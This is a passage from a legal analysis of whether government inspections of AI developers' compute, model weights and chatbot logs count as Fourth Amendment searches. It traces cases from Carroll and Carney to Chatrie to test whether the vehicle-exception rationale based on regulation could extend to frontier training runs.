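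This weakens any defence of the sample power based on regulation, because that defence depends on how much privacy developers expect. Even if a court accepted that frontier developers expect almost no privacy because they know regulators are watching, an inspector who walked into the server hall and plugged a device into a machine would still have intruded on private property to get information. Clause (a) would therefore still authorise a search, and regulation could matter only to whether that search was reasonable.

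Clause (b) authorises a search on either ground, since an inspector who reads a company's internal records is going through its papers. It may also authorise a seizure. The Congressional Research Service defines a seizure of property as "meaningful interference" with someone's possession of it. Copying a file may not meet that definition, because the owner still has the original, but Justice Gorsuch's opinion in *Chatrie* cites *People v. Seymour* (2023), in which a Colorado court found that police interfered with a man's possession of his search history by copying it.

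For clause (c), the answer depends on when and how the inspector tests the model. Once a model is on sale, an inspector can question it as any customer can, and the U.S. Supreme Court said in *Dow Chemical* that a regulator needs no special authority to use methods open to the public. If nobody outside the company can use the model, questioning it over a network still involves no physical entry. The majority in *Jones* left purely electronic intrusions to the privacy test, but the developer should pass that test easily. Examining the weights also gives the developer a property argument. Gorsuch collected state laws that treat computer data as property, and would treat such property as "effects" under the Amendment.

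### When the run sits in a cloud provider's data centre

Many developers train on machines owned by someone else. This affects who can object to an audit, because Fourth Amendment rights are personal. In *Rakas v. Illinois* (1978), police searched a car and found a rifle and shells. The Court refused to let the passengers challenge the search because they claimed to own neither the car nor the items. Justice Alito relied on *Rakas* in his *Chatrie* dissent to argue that a defendant may not assert other people's rights.

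The cloud provider can object to an entry into its building, while the developer's claim is to what it stores there. The best support for the developer's claim comes from cases about individuals. In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court described emails, documents and photographs on Google's servers as things a user "reasonably views as his own". Gorsuch reached a similar result through property law. A tenant can object to a search of a rented house, and a driver who hands the keys to a valet still owns the car. By the same reasoning, a developer that rents machines should keep its rights in the weights, code and training data on them.

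The contract between developer and provider will probably affect the strength of that claim. Gorsuch noted that Google's terms called the data "your" information, let the user edit, export or delete it, and promised to keep others out. A developer has a strong case if it has exclusive use of a cluster and the provider has agreed not to look at what runs there, but a weaker one if the provider can inspect the work whenever it likes.

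The provider can also consent to an inspector walking through its building, but it probably cannot waive the developer's rights in the data. In *Stoner v. California* (1964), the Court held that a hotel clerk could not consent to a search of a guest's room. Other customers whose work is on the same machines have the same protection.

### Records that belong to somebody else

The provider also has its own records, such as how many chips the developer rented and how much power they drew. The developer's rights in those records are much weaker because of the third-party doctrine, under which people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to someone else. The doctrine comes from *United States v. Miller* (1976), where investigators obtained a man's cancelled cheques and deposit slips from his bank. As the Supreme Court described the case in *Chatrie*, the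 customer revealed his affairs to the bank's employees in the ordinary course of business and took the risk that the bank would tell the government. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Court applied the same reasoning to the telephone numbers a person dials.

This helps the government in a compute audit, because several of the figures in the arithmetic check also appear in other companies' files. The answers below are inferences, since none of the cases is about a training run.

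| What the inspector wants | Who holds it | Can the developer object? | Nearest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, code and training data on rented machines | Cloud provider | Probably | *Chatrie*, on documents stored with Google |
| Rental bills and power use for those machines | Cloud provider | Probably not | *Miller* |
| Invoices for chips | Chip seller | Probably not | *Miller* |
| Meter readings for the developer's own site | Electricity company | Probably not | *Miller* and *Smith* |
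| Detailed logs of each job on rented machines | Cloud provider | Unclear | Depends on how much of the developer's work they reveal |

The supplier can still object on its own behalf to an unreasonable demand. But an agency that only wants to know whether a training run crossed 10^26 operations may be able to learn most of what it needs without searching the developer.

The Congressional Research Service points out that the doctrine, applied without limits, would also remove protection from most of what ordinary people do online, because customers share information with technology companies simply by using their products. The Court set a limit in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating robberies had used a court order, but no warrant, to get phone company records showing which cell towers a suspect's phone had connected to, and therefore roughly where he had been. The Court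 held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search.

The Court gave two reasons for not applying *Miller*. First, location records reveal far more than a bank slip, because they show a person's visits to homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters. Second, people do not really choose to share them, because a phone creates a record whenever it connects to a cell tower and hardly anyone can live without a phone. The Court called the decision narrow and left *Miller* in place.

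### What the Supreme Court decided in Chatrie

In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Witnesses and camera footage suggested that he had been on a mobile phone as he approached, and the police had no other lead. They obtained a geofence warrant, which draws a boundary around a place and orders a company to hand over data about the phones inside it. Google had such data from Location History, an optional service that recorded a phone's position about every two minutes. The warrant set a circle with a radius of 150 metres and a three-step process:

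1. Google supplied location data, without names, for every phone in the circle within half an hour of the robbery. There were 19.
2. The police chose nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of their movements inside and outside the circle, still without names.
3. The police chose three, and Google identified the users. One was Okello Chatrie.

Chatrie pleaded guilty but kept the right to appeal, and was sentenced to 141 months, according to the Defender Services Office's *SCOTUS Holds Execution of Geofence Warrant is a Search Under Fourth Amendment* (2026). The appeals court then split seven to seven on whether there had been a search.

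On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that there had been a search. Justice Kagan wrote for everyone in the majority except Gorsuch. In dissent, Alito and Barrett thought Chatrie had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the data. Thomas, the third dissenter, joined only the part of Alito's opinion arguing that the Court should never have taken the case.

Kagan found both of *Carpenter*'s reasons at least as strong here. Location History could place a phone within about 20 metres, while the records in *Carpenter* could only place it within an area of between an eighth of a square mile and four square miles. Users also consulted Location History themselves, as a kind of journal. The government's strongest argument was that Location History is optional and that most account holders don't use it. Kagan replied that nearly everything people do on a smartphone, including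 sending an email, requires a similar choice, and that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

The lower court must now decide whether the warrant was valid at each of its three steps. It can also reconsider whether the police's good-faith reliance on the warrant makes the evidence admissible anyway. Justices Jackson and Sotomayor would have found the second and third steps invalid because the police, not a magistrate, chose whose data to open up.

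An AI inspector might well want to read logs in the same way, starting with an anonymous sample and then asking for the names behind alarming conversations. This would probably still be a search, even with the names removed at the start. The majority made no exception for the unnamed data in the first two steps, and Gorsuch wrote that the search began when the government compelled Google to go through the data at step one. A bare count of events, such as how often a safeguard blocked a request, reveals nothing about any one person and is much easier to defend.

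The decision may have little effect on geofence warrants. Google now keeps Location History on users' devices and says it can no longer answer such warrants, as the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026) points out. If a developer did the same with conversations, auditors would have very little to read under clause (d).

### Two readings for chatbot conversations

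*Chatrie* did not decide whether people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in what they tell a chatbot. Eight weeks earlier, the Congressional Research Service had found that federal courts did not appear to have ruled on the question. Investigators seemed to be getting warrants anyway under the Stored Communications Act, a federal statute that requires anything from a subpoena to a warrant depending on the type of data. This practice does not prove that the Constitution requires a warrant. In September 2025, for example, federal authorities who knew a child-exploitation suspect only by a username obtained a warrant to identify whoever had asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*.

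On the broad reading, *Chatrie* nearly settles the question. Kagan compared location data to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, and a long conversation with a chatbot can disclose more than any of them. Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, note that a prompt is often a whole paragraph in which someone reasons aloud about motives and plans. EFF, a digital-rights group, argues that the government needs a warrant to read a chat thread, which it compares to a handwritten diary. The law firm Fenwick expects the decision to protect other similarly sensitive records.

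Even so, Suarez and Mieczkowski warn lawyers not to rely on *Chatrie* alone, because it concerns location. They would pair it with *United States v. Warshak* (2010), in which a federal appeal court held that people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in emails stored with a commercial provider. The court also held the Stored Communications Act unconstitutional to the extent that it let the government obtain the contents of those emails without a warrant. That part of the ruling matters for clause (d), because Congress cannot override the Fourth Amendment by amending the Act to let inspectors read logs. However, *Warshak* binds federal courts in only four states.

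The narrow reading starts from the Court's holding, which concerns only phone location. *Miller* is still good law. Alito wrote that Google searches, Amazon purchases and Venmo payments "fall squarely within the third-party doctrine", and a government lawyer would add chatbot prompts to that list. State courts have divided over search histories. The law firm Paul, Weiss contrasts *Seymour*, where Colorado's high court required a warrant to find everyone who had searched for certain words, with *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025), where Pennsylvania's did not. Suarez and Mieczkowski report that *Seymour*'s ruling on privacy rests on Colorado's own constitution, which limits its use elsewhere.

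A government lawyer could also argue that a chatbot company is a party to its users' exchanges, as the bank was in *Miller*. An email provider carries a message to somebody else, but a chatbot company's own system processes the message and generates the reply. This is probably the best argument for the narrow reading. Its weakness is that Google also processed its users' location data, both to give them maps and recommendations and to improve its own apps, and the majority still regarded the data as the users' own.

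The broad reading therefore looks stronger for the words of a conversation than for the records around them, such as login times or reply lengths, which are closer to the dialled numbers in *Smith*. Clause (d) covers both without distinguishing them.

Several court orders concern chat logs, but none answers the question. Suarez and Mieczkowski report that a federal judge in Manhattan ruled that attorney–client privilege did not cover a defendant's conversations with Anthropic's Claude. That privilege protects confidences between clients and lawyers, and the Fourth Amendment protects many things outside it, including most people's diaries. In *United States v. Kim*, in June 2026, another Manhattan judge refused to quash a warrant for a defendant's ChatGPT records, so the ruling doesn't settle whether the government needed one. A magistrate judge also ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million anonymised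 ChatGPT logs to the *New York Times* in a copyright suit, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief* (2026). That was a demand by a private litigant under a judge's supervision, which is what clause (d) leaves out.

### Whether regulating the developer lowers its users' privacy

Even if the government persuades a court that heavy regulation has reduced the developer's expectation of privacy, it still has to explain why the same regulation would reduce the privacy of a person who asked the developer's model about a lump in her breast. The best precedent for the government is *Wyoming v. Houghton* (1999). A highway patrol officer stopped a car and noticed a syringe in the driver's shirt pocket, which the driver said he used to take drugs. The officer searched the car and found drugs in a purse on the back seat that belonged to a passenger, Sandra Houghton.

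The Supreme Court upheld the search, 6–3. Officers with probable cause to search a car may also search a passenger's belongings inside it, if those belongings could conceal what the officers are looking for. Justice Scalia reasoned that passengers, like drivers, have a reduced expectation of privacy in the property they carry in cars, in part because police stop and examine cars to enforce pervasive regulation. His reasoning supports the idea that regulating a thing can reduce the privacy of people who merely put their belongings in it. A government lawyer would compare a chatbot user to the passenger and the user's conversation to the passenger's purse.

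The comparison fails in several places. The officer in *Houghton* had probable cause to believe there were drugs in the car and could search only places that might hold them, whereas an inspector under clause (d) needs no suspicion of anyone and may read everything. Scalia also relied on the facts that a passenger is often in league with the driver and that a driver can slip drugs into a passenger's bag. A developer's customers are mostly strangers to it, and it has no obvious way to hide its misconduct in their conversations.

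The amount of information matters too. The Supreme Court noted in *Chatrie* that police making an arrest may search a handbag without a warrant but not a mobile phone, because a phone holds much more information about its owner. A developer's log archive is closer to the phone than to Houghton's purse, and it holds information about millions of people.

*Carpenter* is a more direct obstacle. Wireless carriers need federal licences and work under detailed federal rules, yet the Court protected their customers' location records and did not treat the carriers' regulation as a reason to deny that protection. The bank customer in *Miller* lost because he had given the bank the information, not because banks are regulated. If chatbot users lose their protection, it will have to be for the same reason, and the government would be relying on the third-party doctrine rather than on regulation.

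*Skinner* gives the government a little more support, but mainly for searches of a developer's staff. In that case, the U.S. Supreme Court held that railway employees had reduced expectations of privacy partly because they worked in an industry with pervasive safety regulation. They had taken jobs in which a mistake could kill others. An engineer who approves the release of a dangerous model is in a somewhat similar position, and a court might accept closer scrutiny of that engineer's work messages. But a chatbot's users are more like the railroad's passengers, and the railway rules did not require blood tests of passengers.

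The government could try to lower users' expectations of privacy with a notice above the chat window saying that federal inspectors can read every conversation. The Supreme Court considered a similar case in a footnote to *Smith v. Maryland*. If the government announced on national television that it would enter all homes without a warrant, the Court said, people might stop expecting privacy at home, but their actual expectations could not then define what the Fourth Amendment protects. A notice that the government writes to excuse its own searches should count for much less than one from a private employer or a bank, which can affect what privacy people reasonably expect.

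Users may still have trouble getting these arguments before a judge. Clause (d) does not require that they be notified, so most would never know they had a claim. The developer would know about the audit and could object to the inspection of the logs on the ground that they are its own business records. But under *Rakas* it might not be able to assert its users' Fourth Amendment rights, and a developer that welcomed the audit would have no reason to try.

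## Why vehicles may be searched without a warrant

If an AI audit is a search, the government needs either a warrant or an exception to the warrant requirement. The best-known exception that rests partly on regulation is the one for vehicles. The Supreme Court has given two reasons for it. A vehicle can leave before a judge has time to act, and people expect less privacy in a vehicle than in a home or office, in part because the government regulates vehicles so heavily. A defender of warrantless audits would want to borrow the argument from regulation, which this report calls the vehicle rationale. For about fifty years, however, the Court justified the vehicle exception without that argument.

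### Mobility, from Carroll to Chambers

In September 1921, a federal prohibition agent in Grand Rapids, Michigan, posed as a buyer and agreed to pay George Carroll, John Kiro and a third man $130 a case for whiskey, which they never delivered. Agents noted the men's car, an Oldsmobile Roadster, and a week later followed it towards Detroit, a centre of liquor smuggling, but lost sight of it. In December they met the car by chance, coming from the direction of Detroit. They stopped it and found 68 bottles of whiskey and gin behind the upholstery.

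In *Carroll v. United States* (1925), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the warrantless search of a car. Chief Justice Taft noted that in 1789 the same Congress that proposed the Fourth Amendment let customs officers search a ship on suspicion, but required a warrant for a house, store or other building. He found the same distinction in later statutes on smuggling and on liquor in Indian territory. He reasoned that an officer can readily get a warrant for a building, while a vehicle "can be quickly moved out of the locality or jurisdiction". His argument does not depend on how heavily the government regulates cars, and it treats shops the same way as homes.

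The U.S. Supreme Court weakened the link to mobility in *Chambers v. Maroney* (1970). Two armed men had robbed a petrol station. Teenagers told the police about a blue station wagon carrying four men, one in a green sweater, and within an hour officers stopped a matching car two miles away. They arrested everyone in it, drove it to the police station and searched it there. Under the dashboard they found two revolvers and a glove full of small change from the robbery.

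By then the police had the car and its occupants in custody, so nobody was likely to drive it away. Justice White reasoned that the officers could have searched the car on the road, and that their only alternative was to hold it until they got a warrant, which is also an intrusion. He thought it debatable which intrusion was greater, and concluded that the Constitution allowed either if the police had probable cause.

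Justice Harlan disagreed and would have let the police keep the car for as long as it took to reach a magistrate, perhaps a day. He argued that most people with something private in a car would rather lose the use of the car briefly than have it searched, and that anyone who preferred a quick search could consent to one. He added that the officers had searched this car at the station, found nothing, gone inside to question the suspects, and come back to search again. The majority had not asked whether a magistrate was available in the meantime.

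Harlan had the stronger argument. A car's mobility explains why police may seize it at once, but not why they may search it before a judge has reviewed their evidence. A year later, in *Coolidge v. New Hampshire* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to apply the exception to a suspect's car that officers had taken from his driveway. The officers had known for some time that the car probably played a part in the crime, and the suspect could no longer get to it. Justice Stewart, writing for four justices, warned that Fourth Amendment protection does not disappear merely because the search is of a car.

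### How reduced privacy became a second reason

Regulation first came up in the vehicle-search cases in one about a car crash. In September 1969, Chester Dombrowski, a Chicago police officer, drove a rented car into a bridge in rural Wisconsin while drunk. Local police had the car towed to a private garage, where it was left outside unguarded. They believed that Chicago officers had to carry their revolvers at all times, so one of them went to the car that night to find the gun before anyone else did. He opened the locked boot and found blood-stained clothing and a nightstick. Prosecutors used some of this evidence to convict Dombrowski of murder.

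The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cady v. Dombrowski* (1973) upheld the search of a wrecked car, 5–4, as part of "community caretaking", meaning police work that has nothing to do with investigating crime. The car was unlikely to be moved, so Justice Rehnquist needed another way to distinguish cars from houses. He wrote that states register vehicles, license drivers and regulate the condition of cars in detail, and that cars often break down or crash. Local police therefore deal with cars much more often than with homes, usually without suspecting a crime, and come across evidence in plain view as they do. Regulation matters in this argument because it brings police into contact with drivers, and Rehnquist did not write that it lowers drivers' expectations of privacy.

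Expectations of privacy became prominent the next year, in *Cardwell v. Lewis* (1974). Ohio police investigating a murder took a suspect's car from a public car park and examined its exterior. They had reason to think that its paint would match scrapings from the victim's car. Four justices, in an opinion by Justice Blackmun, concluded that the police did not need a warrant, partly because people have a lesser expectation of privacy in a car. In a passage that later opinions quote, Blackmun reasoned that a car is for transport, seldom serves as a home or a store for personal belongings, and travels where anyone can see who and what is inside.

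The U.S. Supreme Court combined these strands in *South Dakota v. Opperman* (1976). Police had towed an illegally parked car after ticketing it twice, and an officer found marijuana in the unlocked glove compartment while listing the car's contents on a standard form. Chief Justice Burger, writing for a majority of five, gave two reasons for treating cars differently from homes and offices: they move, and their owners expect less privacy in them. On privacy, he cited periodic inspections and licensing, and the fact that police routinely stop cars over expired plates, exhaust fumes, noise or broken headlights. He also cited Blackmun's point that cars travel in public view.

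*Opperman* is an awkward source for a rule about searching for evidence, because the officer was not looking for any. The majority compared the inventory to caretaking and held that it required neither probable cause nor a warrant. Justice Powell, whose vote Burger needed, reasoned instead that a magistrate would have had nothing to decide, because the department inventoried every car it impounded and the officer had no choice about which car to search or how far to go. Powell thought the constitutional difference between houses and cars rested "primarily" on mobility, with reduced privacy as a further consideration.

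Justice Marshall, dissenting with two colleagues, denied that a reduced expectation of privacy could justify opening a closed compartment in a locked car. Earlier cases had relaxed the warrant requirement for moving cars but still required the same probable cause as a search of a home. Marshall also distinguished this search from a safety check, such as testing the headlights, which does not require looking in the glove compartment.

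### The motor home in Carney

*California v. Carney* (1985) contains the U.S. Supreme Court's fullest explanation of why vehicles may be searched without a warrant. On 31 May 1979, a Drug Enforcement Administration agent in San Diego watched Charles Carney take a youth to a Dodge Mini Motor Home in a nearby car park. They closed the shades, including one across the windscreen. The agent had an uncorroborated tip that someone was using the motor home to trade marijuana for sex. He and his colleagues watched it for 75 minutes, then stopped the youth as he left. The youth confirmed that Carney had made such a trade.

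The youth knocked on the door at the agents' request, and Carney stepped out. One agent went in without a warrant or consent and saw marijuana, plastic bags and a scale on a table. A later search at the police station turned up more marijuana in the cupboards and refrigerator. Carney pleaded no contest and received three years' probation.

California's highest court threw out the conviction. It agreed that the agents had probable cause, but said that reduced privacy had replaced mobility as the main reason for the vehicle exception. It reasoned that people who live in motor homes expect roughly the privacy of a house. Giving more weight to privacy than to mobility therefore narrowed the exception.

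The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, 6–3. Chief Justice Burger conceded that mobility alone was "perhaps the original justification" for the exception, but wrote that later cases had established two. His argument runs as follows:

1. A vehicle is readily mobile if someone can drive it away "by the turn of an ignition key", even if it is parked.
2. Police have searched locked boots, sealed packages and compartments under dashboards without warrants. Nobody can see into those places from the street, so visibility cannot explain why their owners have less privacy.
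3. The reduced expectation comes instead from "the pervasive regulation of vehicles capable of traveling on the public highways". Burger cited *Cady* for this, and quoted the passage in *Opperman* about inspections, licences and faulty headlights.
4. The public knows that it has less privacy in cars because of this need for regulation.
5. Regulation and mobility together justify a search without a magistrate's prior approval, "so long as the overriding standard of probable cause is met".

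Both justifications apply when a vehicle is on the highway, or when it could readily be driven there and is parked somewhere not regularly used as a residence. Carney's motor home was licensed, mobile and in a city car park. Burger did not want officers to have to judge each vehicle by its size and furnishings, and he observed that a motor home is well suited to drug dealing. In a footnote he left open whether the exception covers a motor home in use as a residence. A court might then consider whether it was on blocks, licensed or connected to utilities, and whether it had easy access to a public road.

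Step 3 changes the argument in *Cady*, which was that regulation brought police into contact with cars and so exposed evidence to plain view. In *Carney*, Burger set plain view aside and argued that regulation itself lowers expectations of privacy. This broader claim is the one that could apply beyond cars, since many heavily regulated things can't be seen from the street.

Justice Stevens, joined by Justices Brennan and Marshall, dissented. He thought the U.S. Supreme Court should have let lower courts explore a new problem before imposing a national rule. He also rejected both justifications as applied to a parked motor home. It stood a few blocks from a courthouse with dozens of magistrates, and the curtains across its windscreen suggested that nobody was about to leave. The agents could have walked to the nearest phone box and sought a warrant with a 20-cent call. In *United States v.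 Chadwick* (1977), the Court had already refused to let police search a locked footlocker without a warrant merely because someone could carry it off. Stevens found it obvious that people expect more privacy inside a motor home than inside a footlocker.

Stevens compared a motor home to a hotel room or a hunting cabin. The one in this case had bunk beds, stuffed chairs and a refrigerator. He would have required a warrant unless the vehicle was travelling on a public road or a real emergency prevented the agents from getting one. In support, he also cited California's vehicle code, which defined a "house car" separately from other vehicles and allowed people to drink alcohol in its living quarters on the road, but not in an ordinary car. If the rules that govern an object shape what its owner expects, these rules gave motor home owners some reason to expect more privacy than owners of ordinary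 cars.

The Court has kept to the majority's position. In *Pennsylvania v. Labron* (1996), it confirmed that police with probable cause to search a readily mobile car need not show that they lacked time to get a warrant.

### What police still need

Under the exception, an officer decides on the spot whether the evidence justifies a search, and a judge reviews that decision only if somebody challenges the search later. The U.S. Supreme Court said in *Carney*, quoting an earlier case, that "[o]nly the prior approval of the magistrate is waived". The search must still be one that a magistrate could have authorised.

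The exception has required probable cause since *Carroll*, where Taft wrote that it would be "intolerable and unreasonable" to let a prohibition agent stop every car on the chance of finding liquor. Officers may stop travellers without it at an international border because a country may check who and what is coming in. Anyone else using the roads lawfully has a right to pass unless an officer has probable cause to believe that their vehicle is carrying something illegal.

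The agents who stopped Carroll had dealt with him before, knew his car, and came across it on a route smugglers used. The officers in *Chambers* had a description of the car, its occupants and their clothes, and those in *Carney* had a witness who had just left the vehicle. All of them had facts about a particular vehicle, but an inspector on a routine audit would have no such facts about a particular site.

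### Licence checks, border patrols and driveways

In *Delaware v. Prouse* (1979), the Court rejected almost exactly the argument a government lawyer might make in reply, that regulation should justify at least the checks that enforce it. A patrolman had stopped a car only to check the driver's licence and the registration, without seeing a traffic offence or anything else suspicious. He smelled marijuana as he walked up and saw some on the floor. *Cops and Cars* (Maclin, 2019) reports the holding that stopping a car and detaining the driver for such a check is unreasonable except in exceptional circumstances.

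The Court did not doubt that states may require drivers to have licences. But random stops added little to road safety, since most drivers have licences and police can catch many unlicensed drivers when they commit visible traffic offences. The Court weighed this small benefit against the driver's anxiety and the patrolman's unlimited freedom to choose whom to stop. It also said that people do not lose all reasonable expectation of privacy when they get into a car merely because the government regulates cars and their use. Many Americans, it noted, spend more hours a day in cars than on foot.

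*Prouse* came six years before *Carney*, and the two decisions are compatible. Regulation helps justify searching a vehicle without a warrant when police already have probable cause, but it does not let an officer single out a driver to stop without any suspicion, even to check the licence that the regulations require. In *Prouse*, the Court suggested questioning all oncoming traffic at a roadblock as a possible alternative, and said that its decision cast no doubt on weigh stations and inspection checkpoints for lorries.

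In *Almeida-Sanchez v. United States* (1973), Border Patrol officers stopped and searched a car on a California highway about 25 miles north of Mexico and found marijuana. They had no warrant and no particular reason to suspect the driver. A federal statute allowed searches of vehicles within a "reasonable distance" of the border, which officials had defined as 100 miles. The Court held 5–4 that the search was unlawful. The *Carroll* exception to the warrant requirement did not apply because the officers lacked probable cause.

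The government also relied on cases about licensed dealers in alcohol and guns, whose premises inspectors may enter without a warrant. Justice Stewart distinguished these cases because such dealers choose a regulated trade and accept its burdens along with its benefits, while Almeida-Sanchez was not engaged in any regulated or licensed business. Driving also requires a licence, so this distinction treats a regulated business differently from a regulated activity that nearly everyone takes part in. Justice Powell, who supplied the fifth vote, suggested that a judge could approve roving searches on a stretch of road in advance, without suspicion of any particular car, an approach similar to the administrative warrant in *Camara*.

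The exception also extends no further than the vehicle itself. In *Collins v. Virginia* (2018), a police officer was looking for a motorcycle that had twice outrun police and that he believed was stolen. He found photographs of it on Ryan Collins's Facebook page, went to the house in the pictures, and saw what looked like a motorcycle under a tarpaulin at the top of the driveway. He walked up, lifted the tarpaulin, and confirmed from the number plate that the motorcycle was stolen.

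The officer had probable cause, and the motorcycle was as mobile and as regulated as any other. The Court still held, 8–1, that the vehicle exception did not permit him to enter the driveway, because that partly enclosed area beside the house counted as part of the home. Justice Sotomayor wrote that the exception "extends no further than the automobile itself". Justice Alito, dissenting, thought this made no sense, because the officer could have looked under the tarpaulin if the motorcycle had been a short distance away at the kerb. The majority answered that the reasons for the exception concern interests in the vehicle and do not address the separate interest an officer invades by entering somebody's home to reach it.

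The Court took a similar view of *Cady*'s caretaking rule in *Caniglia v. Strom* (2021), a suit against police in which a lower court had extended the rule from cars to houses. According to the Cato Institute, the Court rebuked the lower court and wrote that "[w]hat is reasonable for vehicles is different from what is reasonable for homes". Criminal Legal News notes that the opinion relied on *Collins* in saying that the Court has repeatedly declined to extend warrant exceptions to permit entry into homes. Both decisions show that the Court confines vehicle rules to vehicles, but they concern homes, which get the strongest protection, so they do not settle how it would treat a commercial building.

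### Why fixed checkpoints survive

Police may sometimes stop cars without suspicion. This is consistent with *Prouse* because whether such a stop is legal depends on who chooses the cars and what the stop is for.

| Case | Who chose which cars to stop? | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Delaware v. Prouse* (1979) | The officer on patrol | Checking licences and registration | Unlawful |
| *United States v. Martinez-Fuerte* (1976) | Senior officials fixed the site; agents there slowed all traffic and questioned a few drivers | Finding people in the country unlawfully | Lawful |
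| *Michigan Department of State Police v. Sitz* (1990) | Guidelines required officers to stop every car | Catching drunk drivers | Lawful |
| *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000) | A plan set the number of cars in advance | Finding drugs | Unlawful |

In *Martinez-Fuerte*, the checkpoint stood on the main road from San Diego to Los Angeles. Agents waved most drivers through and sent fewer than one in a hundred aside for questions that usually took three to five minutes. The Court thought this less frightening than a patrol car appearing from behind on a dark road, because drivers could see the signs and uniforms and knew that everyone else was slowing down too. So, unlike the tenant facing an inspector in *Camara*, they did not need a warrant to assure them of the officers' authority.

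*Martinez-Fuerte* covers only stopping and questioning. In *United States v. Ortiz* (1975), the Court had already required probable cause or consent before officers at such a checkpoint searched a car. Officers at a fixed checkpoint also kept some discretion. The agents in *Martinez-Fuerte* decided which motorists to send aside, and they could take Mexican ancestry into account. Maclin criticises the Court for permitting officers near the southern border to stop and question motorists on that basis.

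In about 75 minutes at the sobriety checkpoint in *Sitz*, officers stopped 126 cars for an average of 25 seconds each and arrested two drivers. The Court weighed the harm from drunk driving and how much checkpoints reduce it against the slight intrusion on each driver. It did not need to find that regulation had lowered anyone's expectations of privacy.

Indianapolis got better results from its drug checkpoints, where 1,161 stops led to 104 arrests, about half for drug offences. The Court struck the checkpoints down because their main purpose was ordinary crime control. Otherwise, the Court warned in a passage Maclin quotes, police could set up checkpoints "for virtually any purpose" by adding a licence or sobriety check. A checkpoint therefore needs both a plan that limits officers' choices and a purpose distinct from a general search for evidence of crime. Even then, it permits only a short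 stop, and none of these cases allowed officers to read through what a driver was carrying.

### Criticism of the vehicle rationale, and its best defence

The history above supports the complaint that the Court added the privacy argument later to defend searches that mobility no longer explained. One legal treatise discusses reduced privacy under the heading "Automobile Search Warrant Exception: Lesser Privacy, a New Rationale". Maclin goes further and accuses the Court of relying on "fictitious claims about motorists' privacy interests" to expand police power. The evidence includes an internal memorandum on *Cardwell* from Justice Blackmun's papers, which recommended reversing the lower court because "the man apparently is guilty and no one seems to deny that".

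Maclin draws on Sarah Seo's history *Policing the Open Road* (2019), which argues that courts did more to accommodate police discretion over drivers than to restrain it. Cars turned ordinary citizens into regular lawbreakers, and most of the drivers judges saw had been caught with something illegal. This plausibly explains why the doctrine grew, but it does not prove the later reason wrong, since a court can adopt a rule for one reason and afterwards find a better one.

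The charge of circularity is more damaging. If regulation reduces privacy, a legislature can shrink a constitutional right by passing more regulations, even though the right exists to limit the government. Burger's reasoning in *Carney* is more directly circular. He supported the claim that people expect less privacy in vehicles by observing that they have always been "on notice" that officers with probable cause may search vessels without a magistrate's approval. This justifies the power to search by an expectation that the power itself created.

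The regulation rationale also fits the Court's decisions poorly. Housing codes regulate homes in detail, yet *Camara* required a warrant to inspect them. In *Chadwick*, the Court gave a locked footlocker more protection than a car, partly because officials do not regularly inspect luggage. Four justices drew the same contrast in *Robbins v. California* (1981), a U.S. Supreme Court decision about wrapped packages in the back of a station wagon. Justice Powell, concurring, called the law on car searches "intolerably confusing". A year later, in *United States v. Ross*, the Court changed course and let police with probable cause to search a whole car open the containers inside it without a warrant. A suitcase is no more regulated on a pavement than in a car, so regulation cannot explain why police may open it there.

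The best defence comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioner*, filed in *Carney* in support of California. The brief argues that drivers know from experience that police may stop a car over a broken light, examine it after a crash or tow it away, so they cannot reasonably expect the privacy of a house or even a motel room. A search based on a mistaken view of the evidence therefore does less harm in a car than in a home, and there is less need for a magistrate to prevent the mistake.

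This argument partly avoids the circularity, because states introduced number plates and brake inspections to make roads safer, not to make searches easier, and frequent contact with police followed. Regulation also has little to justify here, since officers must still have probable cause. The argument deals less well with the mismatch that Marshall identified, because a driver who is used to questions about a headlight has not agreed to a search of the boot.

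The Department of Justice also conceded that a large motor home at a campsite, connected to water and electricity, should have the protection of a dwelling even though someone could still drive it away. Such a vehicle may have the same plates and registration as it had on the road, but its owner is using it differently and the police are less likely to have routine business with it. So even on the government's account, the number of rules that apply to a thing does not determine how much privacy its owner can expect. The vehicle rationale is most convincing where regulation has made official inspection a familiar part of using the thing, and much less convincing where the rules rarely lead to inspections.

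## Comparing a training run with a regulated vehicle

No court appears to have treated a training run, a data centre or an AI model as a vehicle, so a lawyer who wants the vehicle rationale to cover them has to argue by analogy. The government once tried a similar argument about luggage and lost, and the reasons it lost show how a court would probably make the comparison.

### The best case for the analogy

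A government lawyer would start with *California v. Carney*, where the U.S. Supreme Court attributed drivers' reduced privacy to regulation, not to passers-by being able to see into cars. On that reasoning, a developer cannot defeat the analogy merely by pointing out that nobody can see into its server hall. The Court also observed in a footnote that lower courts had readily applied the automobile exception to other vehicles, and cited a case about an aeroplane.

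The lawyer would then argue that frontier models resemble cars in several ways. Both can hurt strangers, and governments regulate both for that reason. Developers who train above 10^26 operations know that the law singles them out. Between October 2023 and January 2025, as Rahman recounts, a federal executive order required them to report such runs and disclose how they managed security risks. A released model also acts among the public, since AI agents browse websites and send messages. Someone can send its weights to another country in less time than it takes to drive across a city. Compute records are also less personal than much of what people keep in their cars, so a mistaken search of them would do less harm.

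This argument would be much stronger if Congress changed the law first. Congress could, for example, require a licence for every model above the threshold, a registered identity for every chip, and monthly visits to each site by federal examiners. After a few years, a developer would be much like the driver in the Department of Justice's *Carney* brief, who knows from experience that officials often have reason to deal with the car.

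### The luggage case

In May 1973, railway officials in San Diego noticed two people loading a footlocker onto a train for Boston. It was unusually heavy and leaking talcum powder, which smugglers often use to mask the smell of drugs. Federal agents met the train with a dog, which signalled that the footlocker contained drugs. The agents waited until the suspects had lifted it into the boot of a car, then arrested them and took the footlocker to a federal building. An hour and a half later, they opened it without a warrant and found marijuana.

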